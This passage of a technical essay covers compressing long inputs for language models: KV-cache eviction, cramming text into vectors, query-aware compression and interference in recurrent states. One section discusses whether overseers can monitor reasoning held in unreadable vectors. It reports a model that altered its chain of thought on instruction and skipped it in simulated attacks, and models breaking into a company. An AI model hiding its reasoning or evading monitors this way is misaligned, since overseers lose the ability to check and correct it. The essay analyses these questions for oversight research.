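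Kim's own retrieval test shows that such an average can hide failures to retrieve specific details. The test placed a "magic number" in texts of 512 to 4,096 tokens and asked a 1.5-billion-parameter model to return it. With the full cache, the model was right at least 98% of the time at every length. With a limited window, accuracy was close to zero until the window was long enough to include the number, and a 512-token window was too short for texts of 2,048 tokens or more. A 3% rise in perplexity is about 0.04 bits per token, or about 4,300 bits over 100,000 tokens. The same rise could come from a tiny loss on every token or from a loss of 20 bits on each of some 200 tokens, such as names and amounts that the model could no longer look up.

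The next-token prediction may also understate how much a model still depends on old text. In a separate test, Kim examined the last layer's query vector, which determines what the model retrieves from its cache. A coarse version of this vector depended on distant text for longer than the prediction did. Its exponent was 0.33 in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.41 for the prediction, and 0.19 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.45. At 0.19, halving the difference takes a window about 38 times as long.

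Real systems may lose less than these tests suggest. Kim gave each model only the shortened text, so it never processed the rest. A system that evicts cache entries has already processed the deleted text, and the entries it keeps can still contain traces of it. Kim did not measure this difference, and nearly all the models had 3 billion parameters or fewer.

### How much one vector can hold

Even if later reasoning needs only a few thousand bits, a model must be able to read them from a small state. The best evidence that it can comes from Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. Compressors that turn text into vectors had typically been lossless only up to about ten tokens per vector, although a vector of several thousand numbers should have room for far more. To find out how much a vector could hold, Kuratov and colleagues did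 without a compressor and searched for a suitable vector for each text separately:

1. Put one vector of random numbers in front of the text, in the place where a token's vector would normally go.
2. Run the model over the vector and the text, and measure how well it predicts each token of the text.
3. Adjust the numbers in the vector to improve the predictions, leaving the model itself unchanged.
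4. Repeat this up to 5,000 times, or until the model predicts every token correctly.

For larger models and longer texts, the search took 10 to 20 minutes on a GPU, and every new text needed its own search.

Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce 1,568 tokens of a book from a single vector with at least 99% accuracy. It did equally well on fan fiction published after October 2024, so it was not just reciting books from its training data. The limit for random words was 792 tokens, but the vector supplied nearly the same amount of information in all three cases. Kuratov and colleagues measured this as the number of bits by which the vector reduced the model's total uncertainty about the text, and found about 4,870 for books, 4,770 for fan fiction and 4,540 for random words. A vector thus holds a roughly fixed number of bits, so more tokens fit when each one is easier to predict, as the entropy argument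 implies.

The vector has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits, so the model used about 7% of its nominal capacity. The number of tokens a model could store grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors. Kuratov and colleagues extrapolate that the 8-billion-parameter model could store all 120,000 tokens of *The Hobbit* in 128 vectors. The cache for the book would then take about 17 MB instead of 16 GB, but nobody has shown this for a whole book.

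In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) examined what these vectors are good for, starting with a weakness in the original test. That test gave the model the correct earlier tokens at every step, even when the model had predicted them incorrectly. When Llama 3.1 8B had to continue from its own output, it reproduced only about 40% of the text on average, despite 99.96% accuracy on the original test. The few errors on the original test tended to fall on the first two tokens, and when the model had to continue from its own output, a mistake there made everything after it go wrong.

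Tarasov and colleagues searched for a vector that encoded the first token alone, then added one token at a time and continued the search until the model could reproduce the whole text so far. The resulting vectors held 1,438 tokens on average, and the model wrote out every one correctly without help. How much text can be recovered depends on the model that reads the vector. Qwen3-8B could recover 119 tokens from a vector with only its first layer, compared with 774 with all 36 layers.

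More seriously, these vectors interfere with other tasks. Tarasov and colleagues compressed the text of each test question into a vector and put it in front of the full question. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 62% to 41%. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it fell from 64% to 43%. Guessing would give 25%. On MMLU, a broad exam for which the model had to write its answers, accuracy dropped almost to zero, while a random vector did little harm.

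The damage came from the first few layers. When Tarasov and colleagues stopped the model from attending to the vector in those layers, accuracy on HellaSwag returned to normal, but the model could no longer reproduce the text. Reciting the text seems to interfere with everything else the model does. This isn't surprising, since Tarasov and colleagues had optimised the vectors only for reproduction, but it means that being able to recover a text from a state is no evidence that a model can reason from it.

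A system could get around this by having the model write out the text first and then answer from the copy. But that would rebuild the full cache, and a list of token IDs would allow the same thing in less space. For 1,568 tokens, the list takes about 3.3 KB and the vector takes 8.2 KB.

A practical compressor would also have to produce its vectors in a single reading, without a search. Cramming gives little reason to expect that a compressor could produce these particular vectors that way. Kuratov and colleagues found that repeated searches for the same text ended at widely scattered vectors, and that moving in a straight line from one to another introduced errors. Tarasov and colleagues tried restricting the vectors for 50 texts to combinations of the same 256 learned directions. This worked for those texts, which averaged 742 tokens each, but the same directions could store only about 9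 tokens per text for 50 new texts. If the reading model stays fixed, there seems to be no common code for a compressor to learn, though a compressor trained together with its reader could still develop one.

### Whether being forced to compress helps

The arguments so far have been that compression does little harm. In *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers* (2025), an essay from his research group, Goomba Lab, Mamba co-designer Albert Gu suggests that it may be an advantage. He compares a transformer to a database that stores every item for later use, and a recurrent model to a brain with a limited memory that it constantly updates. A recurrent model can't memorise a phone book in one reading, but neither can a person, and people reason well enough. Gu asks whether compressing information into a smaller state forces a model to learn more useful patterns and abstractions.

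Gu's main evidence comes from models that read text one character at a time. On such text, Mamba predicted better than a transformer trained on the same data, even though the transformer used twice as much computation. With ordinary tokens, he reports, the two would be about equal or the transformer slightly ahead. Mamba also did better on DNA, which has a four-letter alphabet. His explanation is that a single character or DNA letter means little by itself, so storing each one separately helps little, and a model does better if it has to combine them into larger units. He proposes a test that inserts meaningless filler tokens into a text, which enlarges a transformer's cache but not a recurrent state.

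This argument is weakest for the documents that concern most users. Gu considers attention indispensable for text in ordinary tokens, because words and parts of words are worth remembering individually, and he concedes that recurrent models are poor at recalling details. He calls the advantage he proposes "very hard to measure", and his evidence for it is mostly perplexity. The same kind of average barely changed in Kim's experiments while the model failed to find the number.

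Hybrid models offer more direct support. According to Gu, dozens of research groups have found that models predict text best with between three and ten recurrent layers for every attention layer, even leaving computational efficiency aside. He likens this to a person who does most of their thinking from memory and looks up exact details in notes. If that is right, a small state can support most of a model's reasoning. But the attention layers in these models still store something for every token, so the finding doesn't show that the small state would be enough on its own.

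## Two views on whether overseers can check reasoning from a compressed state

A model can answer correctly from a compressed state even when overseers can't check what its answers depend on. Developers and auditors currently do much of their checking by reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. Most of the arguments below come from a debate about whether that text will stay informative. They also apply to long inputs, because an agent's history includes its own earlier reasoning, and compressing the history also compresses that reasoning.

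### The pessimistic argument

1. People and other models can read text, so overseers can check reasoning that a model has written down. Nobody can yet read vectors reliably.
2. Once a compressed state has replaced the original, nobody can compare the two to find out what the state kept.
3. Training that rewards only good answers does nothing to keep a state legible.
4. Overseers therefore can't check the reasoning of a model that works from vectors, and further training is unlikely to help them.

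The main support for checking a model's reasoning by reading it comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose 41 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its argument rests on the structure of a transformer, in which information moves from lower layers to higher ones. A result from a high layer can return to the low layers only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back in. A long enough chain of steps must therefore pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory. People can usually understand this text because the model learned to write from human writing. Korbak and colleagues stress that this guarantees only that some of the reasoning is visible, since a model could still do the incriminating part outside the text.

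They also explain why the text might not stay legible. Much of the training of reasoning models rewards only the final answer, and in earlier experiments such training made models drift away from ordinary English. Rewarding the reasoning for looking good may be worse, because the text could become a less faithful account of how the model decides. New architectures could remove the need for text by letting a model carry out long reasoning in vectors. A memory made of vectors would likewise let a model pass on its conclusions without writing them down.

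*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario about a fictional AI company, describes such a memory. In March 2027 of the story, the company's model stops relying on written notes and instead feeds its internal vectors back into its early layers. The scenario calls this "neuralese" because people would find the vectors hard to interpret. The company makes the change because vectors can hold more information than text. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits, while one of the model's internal vectors consists of thousands of 16-bit numbers. By the scenario's estimate, neuralese could transmit over 1,000 times more information, though this figure is nominal. Kuratov and colleagues managed to store 4,870 bits in one vector, about 290 times as much as such a token can carry.

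The model's long-term memory in the story is also "a bundle of vectors instead of text". Some memory banks last for a single task, and others are shared by all of a company's agents. To learn what the model is thinking, researchers must either ask it to translate or use limited tools for interpreting the vectors.

The scenario's authors hedge this prediction. In 2025 they knew of no leading company that used neuralese in its best models, and they suspected that the gain was too small to justify slower training. A transformer can train on all the tokens of a known sentence at once, but with neuralese each step has to wait for the vector from the step before. They expected the trade-off to look much better by April 2027. They also said that the first AI systems to automate AI research might still think in mostly faithful English, which would make their story more optimistic. *13 Arguments About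 a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, an essay from the research group Aether, adds that the internet has a vast amount of reasoning in words for models to learn from, but nothing comparable in vectors.

The pessimists' weakest premise is that nobody can compare a compressed state with its original. A list of tokens takes so little storage that a system can nearly always keep it, compress it again and compare the answers. The premise does hold if someone has discarded the text or if it never existed, as when a model stores its own conclusions directly as vectors. The pessimists therefore have a stronger case about a model's memory of its own reasoning than about its memory of a document it was given, such as a contract.

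The claim about training also needs a qualification, because training a compressor to reproduce its source text does favour legibility. The compressor has to keep the words in a form that a decoder can recover. But as Tarasov and colleagues found, a model that can recite a text from a vector may still be unable to reason well from it.

### The optimistic argument

1. Engineers can record every number in a compressed state. If the model has no other access to the input, everything it still has from the input is in those numbers.
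2. They can change or erase part of the state, or change the input it came from, and run the model again to see whether the answer changes.
3. A full transcript is not transparent if it is too long for anyone to read, and its words may not show how the model reached its answer.
4. Overseers can therefore check reasoning from a compressed state by measurement and experiment, and may lose little by giving up text.

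*What is neuralese?*, an essay critical of OpenAI, reports that some of its staff answered concerns about monitoring by calling the chain of thought an imperfect, short-term tool. They wanted more work on long-term solutions, such as reading a model's thoughts directly. This is the essay's paraphrase, but OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also accepts that monitoring could be based on a model's actions or activations, the numbers inside it as it runs.

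OpenAI researchers argue in *Monitoring Monitorability* that any partial view of a model may misrepresent the underlying computation, whether it is a chain of thought or the activations at one layer. They also argue that an overseer usually needs only enough information to identify particular things, such as whether an action will cause harm, rather than a faithful account of everything the model did. By this standard, vectors would be acceptable if they let overseers identify the same things.

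*AI 2027* was written by some of the best-known pessimists, but it illustrates how altering and rerunning could work. Each copy of the fictional model has a memory that its overseers can detach and erase. A supervisor asks the model to evaluate a plan and says that the model's own company wrote it. The supervisor then asks again, but says that a competitor wrote it. If the verdict changes, the supervisor can tell, without reading the memory, that something other than the plan's merits affected it.

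The argument from length is partly right. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or some 50 hours of reading. After several OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, a researcher analysing the incident concluded that agents produce too much activity for people to monitor without more AI (Axios, *AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). But monitoring software, or a weaker model that overseers trust, can read text that is too long for people. Investigators can also search text after an incident. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together the Hugging Face attack (Kahn, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, 2026).

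There is stronger evidence that a model's written reasoning can mislead. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, OpenAI tested whether its GPT-6 Astra model could change its chain of thought when instructed to. When the chain ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases. Two earlier models did so much less often, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. In some successful simulated attacks, Astra wrote no chain of thought. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. It found that models that predict text better can do more without writing down their reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes. These results weaken the case for using text to check reasoning, but vectors remain as hard to read as before.

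Overseers can also have every number in a compressed state without understanding what the numbers mean, just as someone can have an encrypted file but learn almost nothing from it without the key. *What is neuralese?* compares the choice to hiring for a high-stakes job, where one could interview the candidate or rely on a brain scan and a research team that might one day decode intentions from it. The essay favors using both if the scan works, but keeping interviews until then.

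Overseers can run experiments without understanding the numbers, but the results are hard to interpret when a state blends many facts. In the contract example, removing any one vector disrupted a dozen answers, so it showed little about clause 31. Deleting the clause from the source and compressing again gives a cleaner test, but it requires the original text, so optimists have as much reason as pessimists to want that text kept.

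The disagreement became public in September 2026, after *The Information* reported that Astra used "recurrent depth", a design in which a model runs its vectors through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and his colleagues replied that OpenAI had limited the technique so that the reasoning stayed legible. According to Kahn, Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, but thought OpenAI could take steps to strengthen it. Kokotajlo answered that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. Greenblatt, Pachocki and Kokotajlo all co-wrote the 2025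 monitorability paper, as Constantin (2026) also pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

Astra's loops raise the same problem as a compressed memory of a long input, because both involve work done in vectors that nobody reads. The safety organisation Redwood Research covers both in *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026). It wants companies to publish an independently verified measure called opaque serial depth, which estimates how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without writing it down. It also wants them to disclose whether agents store shared memories as vectors or receive parts of each other's KV caches. Redwood Research notes that sharing caches might allow hidden communication while adding little to opaque serial depth, so that measure alone could miss it.

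### OpenAI's encrypted compaction item

A version of the problem already exists in a commercial product, OpenAI's coding agent Codex. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how its compaction changed. In an early version, the user typed a command to have the model summarize the conversation, and Codex continued from that summary. Codex now automatically calls a dedicated OpenAI service when the conversation reaches a set length. The service returns a shorter list of items, including one with encrypted content that "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation".

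According to OpenAI's documentation, which a developer quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, the user's messages stay word for word, while a single encrypted item replaces the model's earlier messages, tool calls, tool results and encrypted reasoning. xAI, which makes the Grok models, offers a similar item and tells customers not to parse or modify it.

Such an item can be unreadable because it is encrypted, and also because some or all of its contents may be vectors rather than text. If it contains an ordinary written summary, OpenAI can decrypt it with the key and read it, or let an auditor do so. If it contains vectors, decryption produces a list of numbers, and OpenAI's own staff would face the problem that the pessimists describe. A customer can't tell these cases apart, because both look like a meaningless string.

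Encrypted content does not necessarily consist of vectors. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that Codex also encrypts the tasks a main agent gives its subagents. Developers used to see a readable task description in the session history, but now they see an unreadable string.

Public information about the contents of the compaction item is limited:

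- **OpenAI can decrypt it.** The model couldn't continue from the item otherwise. Bolin explains that for customers who have asked OpenAI not to store their data, the company keeps the decryption key but not the data.
- **It can include exact tool descriptions.** If a developer adds tools during a conversation, automatic compaction saves their descriptions in order inside the item, according to OpenAI, and they survive repeated compaction. This part is presumably text or something equally exact, but the rest need not be.
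- **OpenAI's terms for it point in different directions.** Researchers often use "latent" for internal vectors, but in ordinary English it can just mean implicit. OpenAI's guide elsewhere calls the result a summary. In ExOpenAI, an unofficial programming library for OpenAI's service, the field's description is "the encrypted content of the compaction summary".
- **The size limit leaves both possibilities open.** The same library gives a maximum of 10,485,760 characters, or about 8 MB of data in the usual encoding. For a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, that is enough for about 960 vectors, or for millions of characters of prose. It would hold an uncompressed KV cache for only 60 tokens.

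"Summary" is the plainer description and suggests text, but none of this settles the question.

Customers who have saved the conversation can still test whether the item is sufficient by comparing answers from the full history with answers from the compacted version. One developer in the forum thread asked about information that only the encrypted part contained and reported that the reply was completely accurate. Another participant, who would use compaction only for the oldest turns, objected that customers can't observe its quality. The comparison also doesn't show what else the item carries forward, and customers can't check the item against the model's earlier reasoning because OpenAI had already encrypted that too.

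### Reading a state and tracing an answer

The two views disagree about whether anyone can read the contents of a compressed state and whether anyone can trace an output to the part of the input it came from. One may be possible without the other. A decoding tool might recover clause 31 from the state even though the model's answer of "no" came from its training. Conversely, deleting the clause and compressing the contract again could show that the answer had depended on it, even if nobody could read the state.

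## Whether the question is known when the input is compressed

A model can need far less memory if it knows the question before it reads the input. Suppose a phone book lists 1,000 names, each with a random ten-digit number that takes 33.2 bits to store. A model that knows which name to look up before it reads the book can keep that one number and ignore the other 999 entries. If it learns the name afterwards, it has to keep all 1,000 numbers, which take about 33,200 bits.

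Much of the disagreement about small states comes down to whether the question is known when the input is compressed. The proofs that a fixed-size state must fail assume that the question comes after compression and can be about anything in the text. The figures that make a small state look sufficient, such as one bit for whether the buyer can cancel in month six, measure the information needed to answer a known question. Both results hold for a phone book, where a system must keep every number unless it knows in advance which ones it will need. Which result applies to a real system depends on how much the system can know about future questions when it compresses the input.

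### What it costs not to know

Colaco and Lahjouji argue that a query-agnostic method must spread its budget of $B$ bits over all possible questions, which leaves roughly $B-H(Q)$ bits for each. $H(Q)$ is the entropy of the question, the number of bits it takes to specify which question someone asked. A query-aware method can use all $B$ bits, so they call $H(Q)$ "the precise price of not knowing the query".

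If every name in the phone book is equally likely to be asked about, $H(Q)=\log_2 1{,}000\approx 10$ bits. A state of 43 bits can hold one number and a note of whose it is, which answers one question in a thousand, but by the formula it would be enough to answer any question about the book. A state of 1,000 bits can hold only 30 complete numbers, enough for 3% of the questions, and Fano's inequality rules out doing much better. Yet by the formula, 990 bits would be left for each question, about thirty times what a number needs.

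The formula counts the bits needed to identify a question, whereas a state made in advance has to hold the answers to all of them. The survey's lower bound on errors is sound, but nothing in its derivation produces the term $H(Q)$. The actual cost is the difference between the information needed for all the questions together and the information needed for one:

$$I(Y_1,\dots,Y_m; H\mid Q_1,\dots,Q_m)-I(Y;H\mid Q).$$

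For the phone book, this is about 33,200 − 33 bits, or nearly the whole book. $H(Q)$ can also overestimate the extra bits needed when the question is unknown. If all 1,000 people share one office number, 33 bits are enough to answer every question, so not knowing the name before compression adds no bits, although $H(Q)$ is still 10 bits.

Colaco and Lahjouji list the lower bound on memory for exact attention as a special case of their framework, but the bound contradicts their formula. In the game that Haris and Onak used, Bob must recover one cell of a table from a message Alice sends him. With 65,536 tokens and 128 numbers per token, the table has 8.4 million cells, and it takes 23 bits to identify Bob's cell. If Alice knew which cell he needed, she could send him one bit. Because she doesn't, the length of her message has to grow in proportion to the number of cells.

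### Knowing what kind of question will come

A system seldom knows the exact question in advance, but it may know what people usually ask. Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *The risk of KV cache compression*, calculated how much this helps. They analyse a single attention head, as follows:

1. The KV cache is a set of tokens with weights that add up to one. When a query $q$ arrives, attention multiplies each token's weight by how close its key is to the query, and averages the values accordingly. This is ordinary attention in a different notation.
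2. A compressed cache is a set of at most $K$ tokens with weights of its own. They may come from the original or be new ones that a training procedure has made up, so the analysis covers learned caches as well as eviction.
3. The error is the average squared distance between the outputs of the full cache $P$ and the compressed cache $\hat P$, taken over the distribution $\nu$ of queries that arrive after compression:
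$$\mathcal{E}=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\nu}\,\big\|\text{Att}(q\mid P)-\text{Att}(q\mid\hat P)\big\|^2.$$
4. Giving one token slightly more weight would shift the output for some queries and not for others. The covariance of these shifts across tokens has eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$, and each one measures how much the tokens differ in one direction that the future queries can detect.

The best error that a method can guarantee, apart from constant factors, is then

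$$\frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_3+\dots}{K}\ \text{ without }\nu,\qquad \frac{\lambda_{K/3+1}+\lambda_{K/3+2}+\dots}{K}\ \text{ with }\nu.$$

Random sampling already achieves the rate for unknown queries. The average of $K$ tokens drawn at random, in proportion to their weights, approximates the full cache, and doubling $K$ halves the squared error. A compressor with access to $\nu$ can do better by preserving the $K/3$ most important directions exactly and sampling only for the rest. For example, if the outputs for future queries depend on only 100 directions, 300 well-chosen tokens are enough to reproduce those outputs with no error.

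Haverbeck and colleagues construct a cache to show that no query-agnostic method can improve on the sampling rate in general. The cache has $2K$ tokens, with keys so far apart that a query matching one key returns almost exactly that token's value. If the cache is compressed to $K$ tokens, each can stand in for at most one of the original values, so at least half the lookups come out wrong. A query-agnostic compressor fails here because it has to prepare for all $2K$ keys. If it knew which single key would be looked up, it would need only two tokens to give the right output.

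This argument requires attention that can pick out single tokens, which requires keys and queries with large enough norms and enough dimensions. Other researchers have proved that when attention is more diffuse, a small cache can be accurate for any input.

Knowing the distribution of questions also helps only if it is concentrated. Someone who knows that callers will ask for every name equally often still has to store the whole phone book. Haverbeck and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their cache.

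The guarantee is also for the worst case, and its constants are loose. For values of length at most $V$, the proof shows that the average squared error is at least $V^2/80{,}000$, a typical error of about 0.4% of $V$. Some query-agnostic method could therefore be more accurate than random sampling by a large constant factor even on this cache, and it might do better still on caches from real text.

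Haverbeck and colleagues tested a practical version with Qwen3-32B on the longest texts in LongBench-v2, a set of multiple-choice questions. Their algorithm repeatedly merges two $K$-token summaries and reduces the result to $K$ tokens. The full cache scored 37.0%. With about 95% of the cache removed, random sampling and SnapKV both scored 34.3%, StreamingLLM scored 32.4%, and a version that groups similar tokens and samples from each group matched the full cache.

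The standard errors of about 4.6 points imply around 108 questions, so the best and worst results differ by only five answers. The grouping also weighted every direction equally and used no information about likely questions. The experiment shows that random sampling is a respectable baseline, but it doesn't test whether knowing the distribution of questions helps.

### How eviction rules estimate what will matter

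Eviction rules use what the model has already processed to predict which tokens later queries will need. StreamingLLM uses recency, H2O uses accumulated attention, and SnapKV uses attention from a window at the end of the prompt. SnapKV's window contains the question only if the prompt ends with it. If a system compresses the document alone, the window contains the document's closing lines. The version of SnapKV in *RestoreKV* (2026) uses the final 32 tokens. In the supply contract, these might be the signature block, which doesn't help predict whether someone will ask about cancellation.

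In *How Query Visibility Changes KV-Cache Compression Rankings*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) ran each compression method twice on the same 650 problems, once with the question visible during compression and once with it added afterwards, to measure how much the difference matters. The problems came from RULER, a synthetic benchmark that includes finding facts planted in long stretches of filler. They used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, texts of about 8,000 tokens, and four levels of compression, from 25% to 90% of the cache removed. For comparison, they also ran three very simple rules, including random eviction and StreamingLLM.

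The table gives each method's average lead over the best of the simple rules, on a scale where a perfect score is 1:

| Method | How it scores a token | Question hidden | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapKV | attention from the last 64 tokens | −0.066 | +0.132 |
| AdaKV | as SnapKV, with the budget divided among heads | −0.018 | +0.154 |
| TOVA | attention from the last token | +0.095 | +0.198 |
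| ExpectedAttention | predicted attention from future queries | −0.051 | −0.027 |
| KeyDiff | how far its key points away from the average key | +0.171 | +0.183 |

When the question was hidden, SnapKV did worse than the best simple rule, which was usually to keep the start of the text and the most recent part. Hiding the question most hurt the methods whose scoring formulas depend most on the end of the prompt. It hardly affected KeyDiff, whose formula contains no query. Luo and colleagues present this pattern as a hypothesis because it rests on only six methods. They left one of the six, H2O, out of the ranking because it needed different attention software, which by itself lowered scores by about 0.22.

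The largest differences came in retrieval with 90% of the cache removed. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.993 with its full cache. With the question hidden during compression, it scored 0.663 using KeyDiff, 0.077 using SnapKV and zero using random eviction. Even with the question available, SnapKV lost most of the planted facts, and the model scored only 0.230.

KeyDiff had no information about the question and still easily beat random eviction, though the random eviction here lacked the weights used in Haverbeck and colleagues' sampling. This is consistent with their theorem, which concerns what a method can guarantee for any questions. RULER's filler is highly repetitive, so the planted facts stand out, and the questions are about those facts. KeyDiff's rule therefore amounts to a good guess about which parts of the input RULER's questions will need. The same rule would do badly if the questions were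 about the filler.

KeyDiff has less of an advantage on natural text. On LongBench, a set of tasks with ordinary documents, its lead over the simple rules shrank to between 0.02 and 0.09 for Llama and Qwen, and it was slightly behind those rules for the third model. Other methods matched or passed it. An unusual clause in a contract uses much the same language as the clauses around it, so its keys might not stand out.

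Other tests also show that SnapKV depends heavily on having the question when it compresses the input. *VarRate* (2026) reports that hiding the question lowered SnapKV's scores by 13.0 and 14.7 points on two models, but changed the scores with an uncompressed cache by less than a point. ExpectedAttention, which predicts future queries, lost 21.7 points in the same paper, although hiding the question made little difference to it in the audit by Luo and colleagues. The performance of such a method depends on how well it predicts those queries, and its results can vary a great deal between tests.

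H2O's results vary even more. Hiding the question lowered its score by only 0.02 in the audit, but *KV-DISTILL* (Chari, Qin and Van Durme, 2025) found a much larger drop on SQuAD, where the model answers questions about short passages. With a quarter of the cache left, Llama 3 8B answered 84.0% of the questions correctly when H2O had access to the question and 56.6% when it didn't. With the full cache, it answered 87.6% correctly. Text length may explain part of the difference. H2O sums attention over all positions, and the question made up only about 0.4% of them in the audit. SQuAD passages average 225 tokens, so even a 15-token question would make up about 6%.

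A cache compressed for one question works poorly for later questions about the same document. *KVzip* (2025) reports that SnapKV was accurate on SQuAD when it compressed the passage separately for each question, but much less accurate when it reused the first question's cache for later questions. A benchmark with only one question per document can't detect this drop. The paper's own method keeps the cache entries that the model would need to reconstruct the text, which avoids favouring any one question but takes extra processing.

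Designing a compression method for unknown questions helps, but heavy compression still lowers scores. *Compactor* (2025) describes one such method. On RULER, it retained 93.8% of the full-cache score with 75% of the cache, 87.6% with 50%, and 59.5% with 10%.

### Reading the input again

The simplest remedy is to let the model read the input again once it has the question. *Just Read Twice* (Arora et al., 2024) proposed this for recurrent models, repeating the document in the prompt. On the second reading, the question is already in the state, so the model can select the relevant information.

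For the phone book, 43 bits are enough on the second reading, with 10 to remember which name to look for and 33 for the number. Colaco and Lahjouji's formula gives the same figure, so $H(Q)$ is the memory needed to carry the question through the text, not the extra memory needed when the question is unknown. The calculation also assumes that the model uses its state well, and Mamba models can fail even when the question comes first.

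Rereading the input for every question takes more computation. If people ask 50 questions about a 40,000-token contract, the model processes 2 million tokens instead of 40,000. Luo and colleagues point out that this gives up most of the benefit of a compressed cache, which is meant to let one reading serve many questions. Rereading is also possible only if the original text has been kept.

### Training on likely questions

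Another approach is to use more computation before the questions arrive. Chari and colleagues trained a compressor that selects important tokens and packs information from the others into their cache entries. They trained it to make the model's next-token predictions from the small cache match those from the full one. On SQuAD it scored 86.6% with a quarter of the cache and no access to the question, slightly better than H2O with access to the question. Training took about three days on eight GPUs for most models, but the same compressor then works for any document.

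Cartridges, which Eyuboglu and colleagues developed, are caches trained for one document each. Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *Cartridges++*, describe the procedure:

1. Divide the document into pieces, and have the model generate questions and answers about each piece.
2. Run the model on these conversations with the relevant piece $\tilde x$ in its context, and record its predictions.
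3. Run the same model with only a small block of trainable keys and values, $C$, in place of the document.
4. Adjust $C$ until the two sets of predictions agree as closely as possible, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

Formally, training minimises the difference between the two predictions, summed over every token $s_t$ of every conversation:

$$\min_C\ \sum_{(s,\tilde x)}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid\tilde x,s_{<t})\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid C,s_{<t})\big).$$

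$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two predictions are identical. The invented questions estimate what Haverbeck and colleagues call the query distribution $\nu$. A Cartridge is still subject to their lower bound, but it can do well if users' questions are roughly like the invented ones. According to Laguna and colleagues, Cartridges keep their accuracy on questions about the document at compression levels where eviction becomes less accurate.

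The procedure may fail to connect facts that are far apart in the document, because the model that supplies the target predictions is given only one piece at a time. If it is given clause 4 of the contract but not clause 31, it may answer that the buyer can cancel on thirty days' notice, and the Cartridge would then be trained to repeat that answer. Larger pieces would reduce the risk but require more compute for training.

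Cartridges also interfere with questions unrelated to the document. Laguna and colleagues tested general knowledge, instruction following, and whether answers wrongly cited the stored document. Cartridges interfered more than the full document did when left in context, while caches made by eviction interfered about as much as the full document. This is probably because ordinary attention can give irrelevant entries little weight, but a Cartridge is trained only on questions about the document, so its training never rewards doing this.

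Laguna and colleagues tried two fixes. The first mixes general questions into the training, using the answers the model gives without any document as targets. The second leaves the Cartridge unchanged and adds a small classifier that removes it when a question looks unrelated to the document. Both reduced the interference on four long-context benchmarks and preserved accuracy on questions about the document. The classifier in effect postpones part of the decision until the question is known.

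### Keeping the original for retrieval

A system can also keep the full text outside the model's working memory, since text takes little storage, and fetch the relevant part after the question arrives. Colaco and Lahjouji conclude from their survey that, at the same budget, methods that can recover discarded material outperform those that can't, and that the advantage comes from questions that depend on that material.

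Retrieval requires an extra search and some rereading for each question, but this is far less work than rereading the whole text. The harder problem is finding every relevant passage, because the answer to a question about a contract may depend on a passage that doesn't resemble the question. A search for "cancel" will find clause 4, but it could miss clause 31 if that clause refers only to a "minimum term of twelve months". This problem doesn't arise with a lookup table that has one entry for each name.

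The model also has to detect when it should search. If its compressed state contains clause 4 and nothing about clause 31, clause 4 will look like a complete answer, and the model may never consult the original. A system can avoid this by searching for every question, though many of the searches will be unnecessary, or by including a short index of all the clauses in the compressed state. But the index would need to mention that clause 31 limits cancellation, so the system would still have to decide in advance what a later question will need.

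## Whether recurrent models fail for lack of room or for poor use of it

A recurrent model that is told whose number to find before it reads a phone book has to keep only that one number, so even a small state should be large enough. Mamba models still often fail at this task. The reason matters because a model that has run out of room needs a larger state, while one that uses its room poorly may only need different training or a better rule for what to store.

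### How pairs interfere in a shared state

With rows and columns exchanged, the rule given earlier for the simplest linear attention is

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+k_t v_t^{\top},\qquad o_t=S_t^{\top}q_t.$$

If every key has length one and the query equals the stored key $k_s$, the layer returns

$$S_t^{\top}k_s=v_s+\sum_{i\neq s}(k_i\cdot k_s)\,v_i.$$

The first term is the right value. The sum is interference from all the other values, each weighted by how similar its key is to $k_s$. The interference disappears only when all the keys are perpendicular to each other, and at most $d$ keys can be if each has $d$ numbers.

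The keys $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ have a dot product of 0.6. Suppose their values are 5 and 2. After the first pair is stored, the state is $(5,0)$. The second pair adds $2\times(0.6,0.8)$, which makes the state $(6.2,1.6)$. Reading with the first key now gives 6.2 instead of 5, because the second pair contributes 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Reading with the second key gives 6.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 5 instead of 2.

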